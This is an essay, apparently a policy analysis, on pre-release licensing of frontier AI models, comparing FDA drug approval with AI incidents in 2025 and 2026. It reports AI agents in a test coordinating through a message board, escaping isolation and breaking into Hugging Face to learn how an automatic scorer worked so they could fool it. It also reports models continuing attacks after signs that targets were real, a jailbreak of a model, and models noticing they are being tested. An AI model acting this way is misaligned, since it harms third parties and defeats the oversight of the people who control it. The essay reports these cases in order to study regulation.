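In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in Claude Code, its tool for programmers. It concluded with high confidence that a group backed by the Chinese state was using it to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the attackers got into a few of them. Anthropic spent ten days tracing the operation, banning accounts and warning the targets. MITRE's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, an entry in a public catalogue of cyber-attacks, identifies the group as GTG-1002.

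Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack. Claude sometimes invented passwords or presented public information as secret, which Anthropic described as an obstacle to fully automatic attacks. This tendency to make things up hindered the spies, but it would be a serious defect in an answer about drug interactions.

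Researchers had predicted this kind of misuse for years. Anderljung and colleagues, for example, included cyber-attacks in their 2023 list of dangerous abilities. Anthropic's own tests had also shown models' hacking skills doubling in six months. The company was struck by how quickly attackers had used those skills on a large scale.

An official who had seen those results could have defined the danger without the espionage campaign. Anthropic argues that the same skills help people defend networks, so the official would still have had to decide whether to accept the danger and, as with Astra, judge the safeguards. Monitoring after release caught the campaign, but only because Claude ran on computers that Anthropic controlled.

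### Harm before release

OpenAI's models did their best-known damage of 2026 during a test. In July the company was measuring the hacking ability of several models, including one that it had built only for internal research. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) sets out what happened:

| Date | Event |
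|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a message for other agents |
| 26 May | An agent reaches the internet |
| Late May | An internal team notices some of this activity |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security investigation after a system fails, then repairs it and resumes testing |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board |
| 11–12 July | Agents break into Hugging Face and extend their access |
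| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19–20 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to its own agents |

The managers who handled the July investigation did not know about the message board or understand its importance. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and found that Hugging Face had already cancelled them.

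METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, examined the agents' messages and reasoning with help from Redwood Research. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve honestly. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. The investigators had good but limited access. They spent only six days at OpenAI and left much of the reading to AI tools that they described as often unreliable, and OpenAI could remove confidential details from their report.

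Researchers had long known about this kind of cheating. OpenAI itself cites a game-playing agent from a decade ago that kept collecting points instead of finishing a boat race. Cooperation among hundreds of agents that were supposed to be isolated is much closer to a new kind of failure.

OpenAI also had software that reads models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI says its system as of August 2026 would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in. The version available in July might have done worse, because OpenAI later used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring.

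A licence required only for release would not have covered the model mainly responsible, because OpenAI never intended to release it. A rule would have had to cover training and testing too. An authority that makes companies test hacking ability would also be ordering them to run dangerous experiments. OpenAI had left out many of its usual safeguards, and it later found that the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT could make a model over 100 times less likely to attack the surrounding systems.

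OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations, beginning in April. In the most serious case, Claude gained access to a database with several hundred rows of real data. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that ran the tests with Anthropic, had left the connection open. Neither company noticed for months, and the two victims Anthropic had managed to reach had not noticed either.

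The same action would have been correct in a simulation but was harmful on the internet, which seems to favour the conceptual reading. However, the models differed in how they responded to signs that a target was real. Claude Opus 4.7 carried on, Mythos 5 concluded despite them that it was still in a simulation, and a newer research model stopped. Anthropic warned against drawing conclusions from three incidents and regards them as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. Even so, "continues an attack after recognising that the target is real" is a defect that anyone could have defined and tested for beforehand.

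### The five cases compared

| Case | Described before? | Could a test have found it? | Found before release? | What revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 misuse, 2020–22 | Partly | The ability, but not how people would use it | Not the pattern of misuse | OpenAI's monitoring of customers |
| GPT-4o flattery, 2025 | Yes | Probably | Some testers sensed a problem | Early use and users' feedback |
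| GTG-1002 espionage, 2025 | Yes | The ability, and to some extent the weakness of safeguards | The ability, but not the campaign | Anthropic's monitoring of accounts |
| Hugging Face break-in, 2026 | The cheating, but perhaps not cooperation on this scale | Probably, with monitoring that OpenAI already had | Some signs, which OpenAI did not follow up properly | Hugging Face's disclosure and an OpenAI security alert |
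| Anthropic's test breaches, 2026 | Broadly | Yes, by checking the connection or reading the records | Not for up to three months | A search of old records |

In the last two cases the harm occurred before release or outside ordinary use, so waiting for customers to find the defect would not have helped.

### What a licence would need to know

Using a model can reveal a kind of failure that nobody had described, or show how often a known failure happens or how much people mind it. The harm determines which of these an official needs to know.

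To refuse a model that could help a beginner make a biological weapon, an official needs a description of the danger and a test for it. A rough estimate of how many people would try is enough, because a single success could kill thousands. The official can also know before the model is released that the public would object.

Flattery is different because some of it is harmless and some people enjoy it, so a limit would have to depend on how often it happens and how much people will accept. OpenAI pointed out in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement about the update, that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and that no single default could suit them all. *Generative AI Misuse*, a 2024 analysis of reported cases, describes similar uncertainty about some uses that are neither openly malicious nor against a tool's terms but still raise ethical concerns. For problems like these, the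 critics are right that an official would struggle to set a limit before people had some experience of the product. But that experience can come from an earlier product, and New York's legislators could draw on the GPT-4o episode when they restricted flattering chatbots for minors.

A licence can't list a failure that nobody has imagined. The clearest example so far may be GPT-5.1's calculator hacking, which was mild. An authority with a suspension power like the one in Hadfield's scheme could respond to more serious unforeseen failures, if somebody noticed and reported them.

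### Predicted and reported harms

Two studies have compared the harms people expected from AI with the harms they later reported. In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) classified 499 public incidents. They found 41 types of harm, and all but one appeared in the earlier literature they reviewed. The exception was AI-generated material flooding places meant for human work, which had forced several magazines to stop accepting online submissions. They attributed only six incidents to a use the developer had failed to anticipate, while 198 involved malicious use.

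The study's findings are strong evidence against the idea that most defects are unimaginable before use, though its method favours this result. It began with existing lists of harms and fitted incidents into them, and a broad enough category will fit almost anything. The study also concludes that rules should differ between applications because text, images and video cause different problems, which critics of licensing would welcome. However, most of the incidents harmed people who were not using the system and had never agreed to have it tested on them.

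The share of each kind of failure was harder to predict. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compares risks that developers listed in their models' documentation, risks in academic frameworks, and 869 recorded incidents. Malicious use accounted for 22% of the incidents, but only 17% of the risks researchers named and 4% of those developers named. Economic, social and environmental harms made up 18% of the researchers' risks but 4% of incidents. The developers were mostly people who share models on Hugging Face, and about 85% of their risk sections had no substance, so their low figure for malicious use may reflect lack of effort as much as poor foresight. The three lists also overlap in time, so the study does not check earlier forecasts against later events.

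Both studies fit what happened with GPT-3. OpenAI predicted reasonably well what people might do with the model, but not what they would do most often. A licence aimed at a few very dangerous abilities could be less affected by that kind of mistake than one meant to cover everyday misuse, because it would not depend on ranking common harms correctly.

### Incidents without a total

Both studies draw on the AI Incident Database, a public collection that anyone can submit to and editors review. By March 2026 it held 1,366 incidents from 5,499 reports, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) notes that most of the database's material comes from news and trade media. A faked video of a politician is therefore much more likely to appear than a fault that a company quietly repaired. The database also treats an incident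 as a single event, which makes slow harms hard to find. It would not include a student who gradually stops thinking for herself, and the harm in the chatbot lawsuits also built up over months.

Nobody knows how many uses to compare these incidents with. Suppose newspapers report 100 incidents in a year when people use chatbots a billion times, and 150 the next year, when people use them three billion times. The rate has halved even though the number of incidents has risen by half. If the newspapers also became more interested in AI, even the rate would be misleading. Anthropic's review is a rare exception, reporting six harmful runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. But those runs were hacking tests without the usual safeguards, so we can learn very little from them about how often Claude harms anyone in ordinary use. In *What Anthropic’s July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations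 Deploying AI Agents*, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautions that the disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic do not establish a pattern across the industry.

Hindsight also makes the table above look more damaging to the critics than it is. After an incident, people can nearly always find an old paper that mentioned the danger, but the same literature contains hundreds of warnings about things that have not happened. An official in 2020 would have had all these warnings but no way to know which mattered. In a fairer test, developers would write down before each release which failures they expect and how often, then count them, as OpenAI did for 20 faults in GPT-5.4. Of the five cases here, GPT-3 comes closest to having such a record, and the expectations in that case were wrong about which kinds of misuse would be common.

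## What drug approval shows about unknown defects

Before a large trial, a drug company has to write down its "end points", the results that will count as success, and agree on them with the FDA. Nobody can list every side effect in advance, and the FDA approves drugs knowing that some dangers will appear later. If a licensing authority had to know every defect first, it could never approve a drug.

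A company tests a new drug in the laboratory and on animals, then asks the FDA for permission to try it on people. Phase 1 trials test for basic toxicity, usually in healthy volunteers, while Phases 2 and 3 test safety and benefit in patients. According to the FDA's *Step 3: Clinical Research*, Phase 3 studies have 300 to 3,000 participants and provide most of the safety data. About 25–30% of drugs move from Phase 3 to the next phase. The company sends its results to the FDA, whose reviewers weigh the benefits against the risks.

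Testing continues after approval. The FDA can demand further trials, called Phase 4, and it collects reports of harm from doctors, insurers and companies. If a new danger appears, it can warn the public, change the label or have the drug taken off the market. The strongest label change is a boxed warning, which describes a serious risk inside a black border.

The arithmetic that limits what failure-free tests of AI models can show also applies to drug trials. If 3,000 people take a drug and none of them suffers liver failure, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. If two million patients later take the drug, 2,000 of them could suffer liver failure.

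### A third of new drugs

Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017), in *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, followed all 222 new drugs and biological products that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. By February 2017, new safety problems serious enough for official action had emerged for 71 of them (32%). There were 123 such events: 61 boxed warnings, 59 safety communications and 3 withdrawals. The median time from approval to a drug's first event was 4.2 years.

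Critics of licensing can say that a demanding review missed something important in nearly a third of the 222 products it passed, and that finding it took years of use. Supporters can say that only 3 of the 222 were withdrawn from the market. In Canada, *How safe are new drugs?* counted 22 withdrawals among 528 new drugs approved from 1990 to 2009, a higher rate but still only 4.2%.

These figures cannot settle the debate over licensing. The sample includes only approved drugs, so it leaves out the dangerous ones that trials or the FDA stopped. A regulator that searches harder for side effects will also find more of them. Downing told Brennan (2017), in *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds*, that the analysis could not show whether the number of later safety events was appropriate.

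Safety events were about twice as frequent among drugs with accelerated approval, which typically relies on a surrogate end point. A surrogate end point stands in for what patients care about, as when a trial measures tumour size instead of survival. Events were also nearly twice as frequent among drugs that the FDA approved close to its deadline. Both groups may have been riskier to begin with, so the study doesn't prove that weaker evidence or hurried reviews caused the difference. Drugs approved in under 200 days had fewer events, perhaps because the evidence for them was clearer.

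AI benchmarks are also surrogate end points, and in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial they overstated how much the models would help novices. A surrogate can mislead officials by overstating or understating the real effect.

Trials also tend to be short. KFF Health News' *Nearly 1 In 3 Recent FDA Drug Approvals Followed By Major Safety Actions* reports that most of the trials behind the approvals had fewer than 1,000 patients and lasted six months or less, but a patient may take the drug for ten years. Similarly, a chatbot may be tested for a week and then used by a teenager for months.

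In 2007, Congress gave the FDA stronger powers over drugs already on sale. *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions* (Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) compared drugs approved before and after the change. The FDA took action within five years on 20.7% of the earlier drugs and 14.4% of the later ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Among the drugs it acted on in that time, the median delay fell from 3.1 years to 1.8. The FDA may now be finding some problems sooner, though the study can't show that the law was the reason.

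### Thalidomide and Vioxx

In September 1960 an American company asked the FDA to approve thalidomide, a sedative that women in other countries were taking for morning sickness. The reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept asking for better evidence of safety. She worried about reports of nerve damage in adults but did not know that the drug could cause severe birth defects, which doctors abroad recognised late in 1961. The company withdrew its application in 1962. Thalidomide harmed thousands of children around the world but only a small number in the United States, where the company had given samples to doctors.

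Kelsey's refusal shows that an authority can refuse a licence without knowing the defect. She had a standard for evidence, and the application did not meet it. But use revealed the birth defects, in countries that had allowed the drug. If every country had waited, Kelsey might have received better data on the drug's effects on nerves and approved the drug.

The FDA approved Vioxx, a painkiller made by Merck, in 1999. A trial published the following year found several times as many heart attacks among patients on Vioxx as among those on an older painkiller, naproxen. Merck suggested that the difference arose because naproxen protected the heart. The FDA added the results to the label in 2002, and millions of people kept taking the drug. In 2004 a trial against a placebo found more heart attacks and strokes among people who had taken Vioxx for over 18 months, and Merck withdrew it.

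The review before sale missed this defect even though it was already defined, since everybody knew that a painkiller should not cause heart attacks. Ordinary use was also a poor way to find it, because many older people have heart attacks anyway and a doctor can't tell which ones a drug caused. It took a controlled trial to settle the question. Someone studying whether chatbots cause delusions has the same difficulty telling which cases a chatbot caused.

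Vioxx was approved too early to be among Downing's 222 drugs, but Bextra, a painkiller in the same family, is one of the three that were withdrawn. It left the market in 2005, also over heart risks, which the FDA by then knew to look for in that family.

### A required test joined to a veto

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, ask whether FDA-style approval regulation would suit frontier models. They define approval regulation as a rule under which the regulator makes a company test its product, then uses the results to decide whether the company may go ahead.

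By this definition, a duty to test and report is not approval regulation, nor is a licence that depends only on filling in forms. The testing and the official decision strengthen each other. The regulator can insist on good tests because it needs the results to make a decision, and the company tests more than it otherwise would because the regulator is harder to satisfy than the company's own managers. Drug companies also expect to submit new products later, so they have a reason to keep the FDA's trust. Most of the cost comes from the experiments rather than the decision.

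Carpenter and Ezell list six conditions that make this work for drugs and explain why frontier AI did not clearly meet them in 2024.

| Condition | Drugs | Frontier AI in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| A product that officials can identify | A molecule | Fine-tuning and added software change a model, and it is unclear when it becomes a new one |
| Companies that officials can identify | High costs and patents make developers well known | The leading developers are known, but cheaper methods could bring in many more |
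| Tests that measure known risks | Researchers know most of what can go wrong and can estimate how often | No established indicators of catastrophic risk |
| Testing that officials can observe | The FDA registers a drug before human trials, and outside experts take part | Developers disclose little and may not record all their tests |
| Development that officials can observe | Insurers and licensed doctors make it hard to sell an unapproved drug | A laboratory may not announce a model, or may train it abroad |
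| A suitable industry and supporting institutions | A manageable number of firms, with doctors controlling prescriptions | No comparable profession controls how people use models |

The first condition affects what regulators can learn after release as well as what they approve. The FDA can combine reports from a thousand patients because they all took the same molecule. Reports about a model are harder to combine if each customer has altered it, because a fault in one version may be absent from another. The fifth condition matters because a thief can use an unreleased model, whereas a drug that fails its trials usually does no further harm. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether some training would need approval too.

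Even the FDA does not fully meet their conditions. They cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had completed only 26 of the 85 follow-up studies they had promised. A rule that lets a company release first and test afterwards needs a way to make the company finish the tests.

### Risks without probabilities

Carpenter and Ezell consider the third condition perhaps the most important obstacle. When the FDA reviews a drug, it can draw on decades of research into liver damage, including how often it occurs and what happens to the patients. They describe two kinds of ignorance about frontier AI. One is Knightian uncertainty, in which people know the possible events but not their probabilities. The other, which they call deep ambiguity, is worse because people don't know all the possible events either.

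Knightian uncertainty can prevent an official from calculating an answer even when the defect is clearly defined. In the two-period example, with a harm of 150, testing first is better than releasing immediately if the probability of a defect is above about 1 in 15. Suppose the official can say only that the probability is between 1% and 30%. At 1%, release is worth 18.4 and testing 9.9. At 30%, release is worth −28 and testing 7. The official could prepare for the worst and require the test, but that means choosing how much risk to accept, which these figures don't determine.

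Preparing for the worst is also a bad general rule, because someone can imagine almost any product causing a catastrophe. Carpenter and Ezell warn that a horrific scenario alone shouldn't trigger the strictest response. Officials would also have to consider how people would probably react to the danger.

Deep ambiguity is closer to what critics of licensing have in mind. Carpenter and Ezell compare the adversarial testing of AI models with the stress tests that regulators applied to financial institutions before 2008, which didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices. Testers tend to study what they have already imagined. *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, a preliminary draft by Carpenter (2024), suggested that inventing scenarios might be at least as important as estimating their probabilities. That would lengthen the list of dangers, but nobody could know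 when it was complete.

Drugs can also have effects that nobody has imagined, but researchers have a fairly short list of organs to check, and no such list exists for a general-purpose model.

### Conditions that regulators helped to create

Carpenter and Ezell say their analysis is not an "impossibility result". They think policy experiments and better tests could overcome some of the obstacles, though they don't promise that regulation will improve or claim that it should eventually require approval.

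Their history of drug regulation explains why they leave this open. A 1906 law let American officials act against bad drugs only after the drugs were on the market. In 1938, after a poisonous medicine had killed more than a hundred people, Congress required a safety review before sale. In 1962 it also required proof of effectiveness. Testing methods improved along the way. The FDA began reviewing drugs about ten years before the best-known early randomised drug trial, of streptomycin for tuberculosis, although its early reviews were much less demanding than later ones.

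Lighter rules for AI could play a similar role. Officials might learn how to define a model from registration and which failures to test for from incident reports. But Carpenter and Ezell see a problem with learning this way, because the first catastrophe could leave society in a position that is hard to escape. They accept that the most serious risks may call for stricter rules from the start.

### What has changed since 2024

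Officials are not much closer to defining the product. Davis Wright Tremaine explains that New York will require a report on each new frontier model, but two versions of the same model can have different abilities, as AISI found with Mythos Preview. Ball and Ramakrishnan's example of o1-mini also counts against using training computation to decide which models to regulate.

The companies behind frontier models have become easier to identify. Large developers must register with New York and disclose who owns them, according to Cybersecurity Law Report. But the register won't identify everyone who modifies a freely available model.

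Testing has progressed the most. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes tests that found a dangerous hacking ability before release. Williams and colleagues could roughly predict the rates of ordinary faults in conversation, so Knightian uncertainty no longer describes those faults well, though it still describes the risk that a model will help someone start a pandemic. Bengio and colleagues also report that models now recognise more often that they are being tested, which is a change for the worse.

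Illinois will require independent audits from 2027, according to The Paypers, but an auditor who checks compliance does not follow each experiment as it happens. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack showed that outsiders can learn a great deal from a developer's records, but it took place after the attack was over. An official who relied on reports from OpenAI's managers during the tests would have missed the same warning signs that the managers missed.

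New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to summarise the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The state would otherwise know almost nothing about models that are never released to the public. But the developers write the summaries themselves, and the law can't reveal a secret project abroad.

Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that freely available models are close behind the best ones, which has made the number of organisations with capable models harder to manage. Courts have begun to put AI companies under some of the outside pressure that drug companies face, as in *Garcia*. But nobody yet decides whether a particular person should have access to a model, as a doctor does with prescription drugs.

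The changes support approval for a few testable abilities in models that a known company keeps on its own computers. They give much less support to a licence that would cover every use or every copy of a model.

### A reason to produce the evidence

The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same history. AI Now, a research organisation critical of the technology industry, argues that regulators should not expect the evidence to exist before they demand it. It cites the law professor Amy Kapczynski, who says people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. Companies will pay for good data if they can't sell their drugs without it.

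Critics of licensing say officials know too little to require approval before release, while AI Now says the lack of an approval requirement is part of why they know so little. The history of drug approval gives AI Now some support, but it doesn't settle whether the knowledge or the requirement came first. Carpenter and Ezell describe pharmacology and statistics developing alongside the FDA, sometimes for unrelated reasons. AI developers also publish many safety tests even though they don't need permission to release their models.

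Requiring approval before release would matter most when a company would rather not publish its test results. OpenAI said that GPT-6.1 Astra had failed to meet the company's standard, but did not say what the standard was. Under approval regulation, OpenAI would have had to show a regulator the results before release, and the regulator could have required OpenAI's competitors to run the same test.

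AI Now also argues that the FDA has the most power before a drug goes on sale, when the company needs its approval, and much less afterwards. Records of withdrawn drugs fit this. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, a review of withdrawals worldwide, found that for drugs launched after 1960, the median time to the first report of an adverse reaction was 4 years and the median time to the first withdrawal was 10 years. Some of that delay was probably needed to confirm the reports, but more patients took the drugs in the meantime.

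Requiring approval before sale also has drawbacks. AI Now says that the FDA's requirements reduce competition, and that industry fees may make the agency too dependent on the companies it reviews. Patients can also suffer while a good drug waits for approval.

AI Now thinks the FDA's approach works best for a particular application of AI, and that identifying every possible harm from the underlying general-purpose model may be intractable. It does not recommend simply copying the FDA for general-purpose models, but it would at least require documentation, and it suggests looking at how financial regulators handle risks to the whole financial system.

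Part of the difficulty is that drug regulators judge benefits as well as harms. A cancer drug may be highly toxic and still deserve approval, because officials know which disease it treats and can measure whether patients live longer. The developer of a general-purpose model doesn't have to claim that it does anything in particular. An official could show that such a model helps people attack computer networks, but would struggle to say how much benefit to weigh against that danger.

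## Pre-release review in the United States in 2026

In 2026 American officials had to weigh that danger against the benefits of real products. They began reviewing models that were good at hacking, but had not yet published a standard for judging them.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic offers Mythos Preview to selected organisations |
| Later in April | The White House opposes giving the model to about 70 more |
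| 2 June | President Trump signs an executive order on voluntary review |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from both, and Anthropic turns them off for everyone |
| 26 June | The government allows some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again; OpenAI offers GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies |
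| 30 June | The government lifts its controls, and Anthropic restores access the next day |
| 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to the public |
| 3 August | An official confirms that the review framework is finished |
| 10 September | The White House has still not published it |
| 29 September | Six companies sign a voluntary accord on safety |
| 3 December | Officials and the companies set dates for audits and internal controls |

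### Access to Mythos Preview

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations that manage critical infrastructure, then proposed adding roughly 70 more. Hindustan Times' *White House Opposes Anthropic’s Plan to Expand Access to Mythos Model*, a reprint from the Wall Street Journal, reports that officials objected on security grounds. Some also worried that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve so many customers without slowing the government's own use of the model. The concern about computing power is unrelated to any defect, since it would apply even to a perfectly safe model.

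According to a law firm's analysis on Mondaq (2026), Anthropic announced on 2 June that it was expanding access to about 200 organisations. In April, officials had opposed expanding it to about 120. The government had published no criteria for choosing the organisations, so outsiders couldn't tell what had changed.

### The order of 2 June

The White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave several agencies 60 days to set up a review. They had to develop a classified benchmark for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and a threshold above which a model would become a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models were covered.

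Developers could then choose to ask whether a model was covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received it, and work with officials to select those partners. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that an earlier draft allowed 90 days and that an early unsigned version would have made the review mandatory.

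The threshold determines which models officials examine, but not what they should do with the results. The order doesn't list the defects that would make a model unacceptable.

The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement. This is narrower than a ban on licensing. Agencies kept the powers they already had under other laws, and companies gained no right they could enforce in court. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used one of those existing powers.

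### The suspension of Fable 5

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards. Late on Friday 12 June, three days after their release, the Commerce Department used national security export controls (Kahn 2026, Fortune) to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either model. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality immediately, so it turned both models off for everyone. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the ban the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model.

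The government's letter did not explain its concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later traced the order to a report by researchers at Amazon. They had found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that led Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic gave the same tasks to less capable models. Several, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the exploit code.

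Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. If it is right, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere, and Guha and colleagues said the same about chatbots and pathogens. An official could reply that Fable 5's underlying capabilities far exceeded those of the other models, so a small gap in its safeguards might lead to a larger one. That worry is reasonable, but a fair rule would have to specify how large a gap is too large. Anthropic argued that if the government recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak, no developer could release anything new.

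The suspension is weak evidence that only use reveals defects. Anthropic had warned at launch that people would find narrow jailbreaks, and American and British government testers had helped attack the safeguards in the weeks before release. Officials lacked a rule for deciding which jailbreaks were serious enough to justify a ban.

The government restored access in two steps. Fortune (2026) reports that on 26 June the Commerce Department sent a letter allowing a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers to use Mythos 5 again, but left the restrictions on Fable 5 unchanged. Four days later the department lifted all the controls. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, although it also flagged harmless programming requests more often.

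Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its models and safeguards, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. It described these promises as an extension of existing cooperation rather than as conditions. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had spent the two weeks ensuring that Fable had "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026). Another developer could not use that description to test its own model. Anthropic says the Commerce Department's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), considered both the original and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If so, the department had banned the model even though its own specialists rated the original safeguards highly.

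### The limits on GPT-5.6

OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 on 26 June, after showing it to the government for about a month. OpenAI announced that it was starting with a small group of partners at the government's request and had "shared" their participation with the government. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government had approved the partners, around 20 companies. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026) reports that Altman told his staff the administration would approve customers case by case, but the criteria were unclear.

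"Shared" differs from "approved" as registration differs from licensing, since only a company that needs approval has to wait. OpenAI agreed to the limits but said such a process should not become "the long-term default", according to the German broadcaster DW.

### Was this licensing?

Dean Ball, who had argued against licensing in April, thought the government had introduced it anyway. In *What Should Be Done*, a late June essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he called the order a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime" and complained that nobody, including the administration, knew the requirements for getting a licence. Ball was a fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation in the spring, but the essay carries a disclaimer that it does not represent the views of OpenAI, which suggests that he had joined the company. If so, his employer was one of the companies waiting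 to release a model.

His complaint about the missing requirements is hard to dispute, but the word "licensing" fits the two cases differently. The ban on Fable 5 was legally binding, but it came after release, so it worked more like a recall. OpenAI received only a request, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic, and a company that doesn't dare to refuse a request is in much the same position as one that needs a licence. The lawyers writing on Mondaq had thought the voluntary review might prove nearly compulsory, because a company that stayed out would risk damage to its reputation and more national security scrutiny.

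The White House rejected Ball's description. In Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), an official denied that the government had cleared the model. "No such permission is required or granted," the official said, adding that release decisions rested entirely with the companies. The official cited the June order as proof. The official's account is accurate about the order, but it doesn't cover the export controls, which left Anthropic no choice.

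Ball also predicted that officials would refuse every request for a general release until a safety standard existed. They allowed Fable 5 back on 1 July and raised no further objection to GPT-5.6 a week later, about a month before they finished the framework. Unless they already had a private standard, they were able to say yes without one. But without published criteria, nobody outside the government could check whether it was treating companies alike. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told The Register that the government's role in choosing partners could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. Anthropic was already in court with the Pentagon, which had labelled it a supply chain risk. The harsher treatment of Anthropic may have had an innocent explanation, such as Fable 5 already being on sale.

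Some people in the industry welcomed the review. TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review* (2026) quotes Victoria Espinel, head of the Business Software Alliance, a trade group for major software and AI developers. She approved of the order's voluntary and phased approach because it would help companies repair weaknesses in critical infrastructure. This is a good reason to give defenders a model early, whether or not the model is defective. George Ng, who runs technology at an AI moderation company, thought the order would give agencies earlier warning of cyber risks without creating an approval regime. Both were commenting on the order, not on the suspension of Fable 5.

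### The unpublished framework

A few days before the agencies' 1 August deadline, Hess (2026) reported in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* that the review process and the definition of a frontier model were still unclear. On 3 August an official confirmed that the framework was finished, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House planned to discuss it with companies the next day. But Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it.

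By 9 September a coalition of groups from the left and right was asking the White House to publish its framework for testing AI models. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) criticizes the secrecy partly on competition grounds, because the large companies had read the framework and most open-source developers had not. Open-source developers most need to know in advance what the government would object to, since they can't recall a model after release. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on 10 September that the framework was still unpublished.

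It makes sense to keep the test questions secret, because developers could train their models on published questions and attackers might get ideas from them. But publishing the pass threshold while keeping the questions secret would have answered much of Ball's complaint.

### No usable standard, or no preparation?

When officials restrict models without a published standard, it seems to confirm that regulators cannot yet write usable tests. But regulators may have been able to write such tests and not tried until the need was urgent. Researchers had named cyber-attacks as a danger in 2023, and OpenAI had published a threshold for them in April 2025.

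Ball's essay supports the second explanation. He writes that some officials and their allies played down the risks for a year, and that a draft order leaked about seven months earlier had dismissed catastrophic risk as a "purely speculative suspicion". The administration hired an experienced person to run CAISI in 2026 and fired him within days. CAISI's other staff were reportedly under a stop-work order for much of the period after Mythos Preview appeared. But the government had some experience to build on. Jurnalul's *Guvernul SUA intensifică supravegherea inteligenței artificiale dezvoltate de companiile tech*, a Romanian report from the spring, says CAISI had by then carried out about 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models.

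The agencies also finished a framework within about two months of receiving the order. This suggests that they could have done it earlier, although a framework that nobody outside can read may be too vague to use. Several kinds of evidence would help to separate the two explanations:

- **Earlier records.** If officials had tried to set a threshold before 2026 and found the tests unreliable, that would support the practical reading. If nobody had asked them to try, it would point to poor preparation.
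- **Agreement between examiners.** Two teams could apply the framework separately to the same model. If they often reached different verdicts, the standard would not be usable.
- **Past cases.** Officials could apply the framework to Fable 5 with the Amazon jailbreak, and to the weaker models that found the same flaws. A sound standard should explain why one deserved a ban and the others did not, or show that the ban was a mistake.
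- **How long it lasts.** Ball thought a standard written in June might be irrelevant by September. If officials have to rewrite the threshold every few months, the difficulty is more than a late start.

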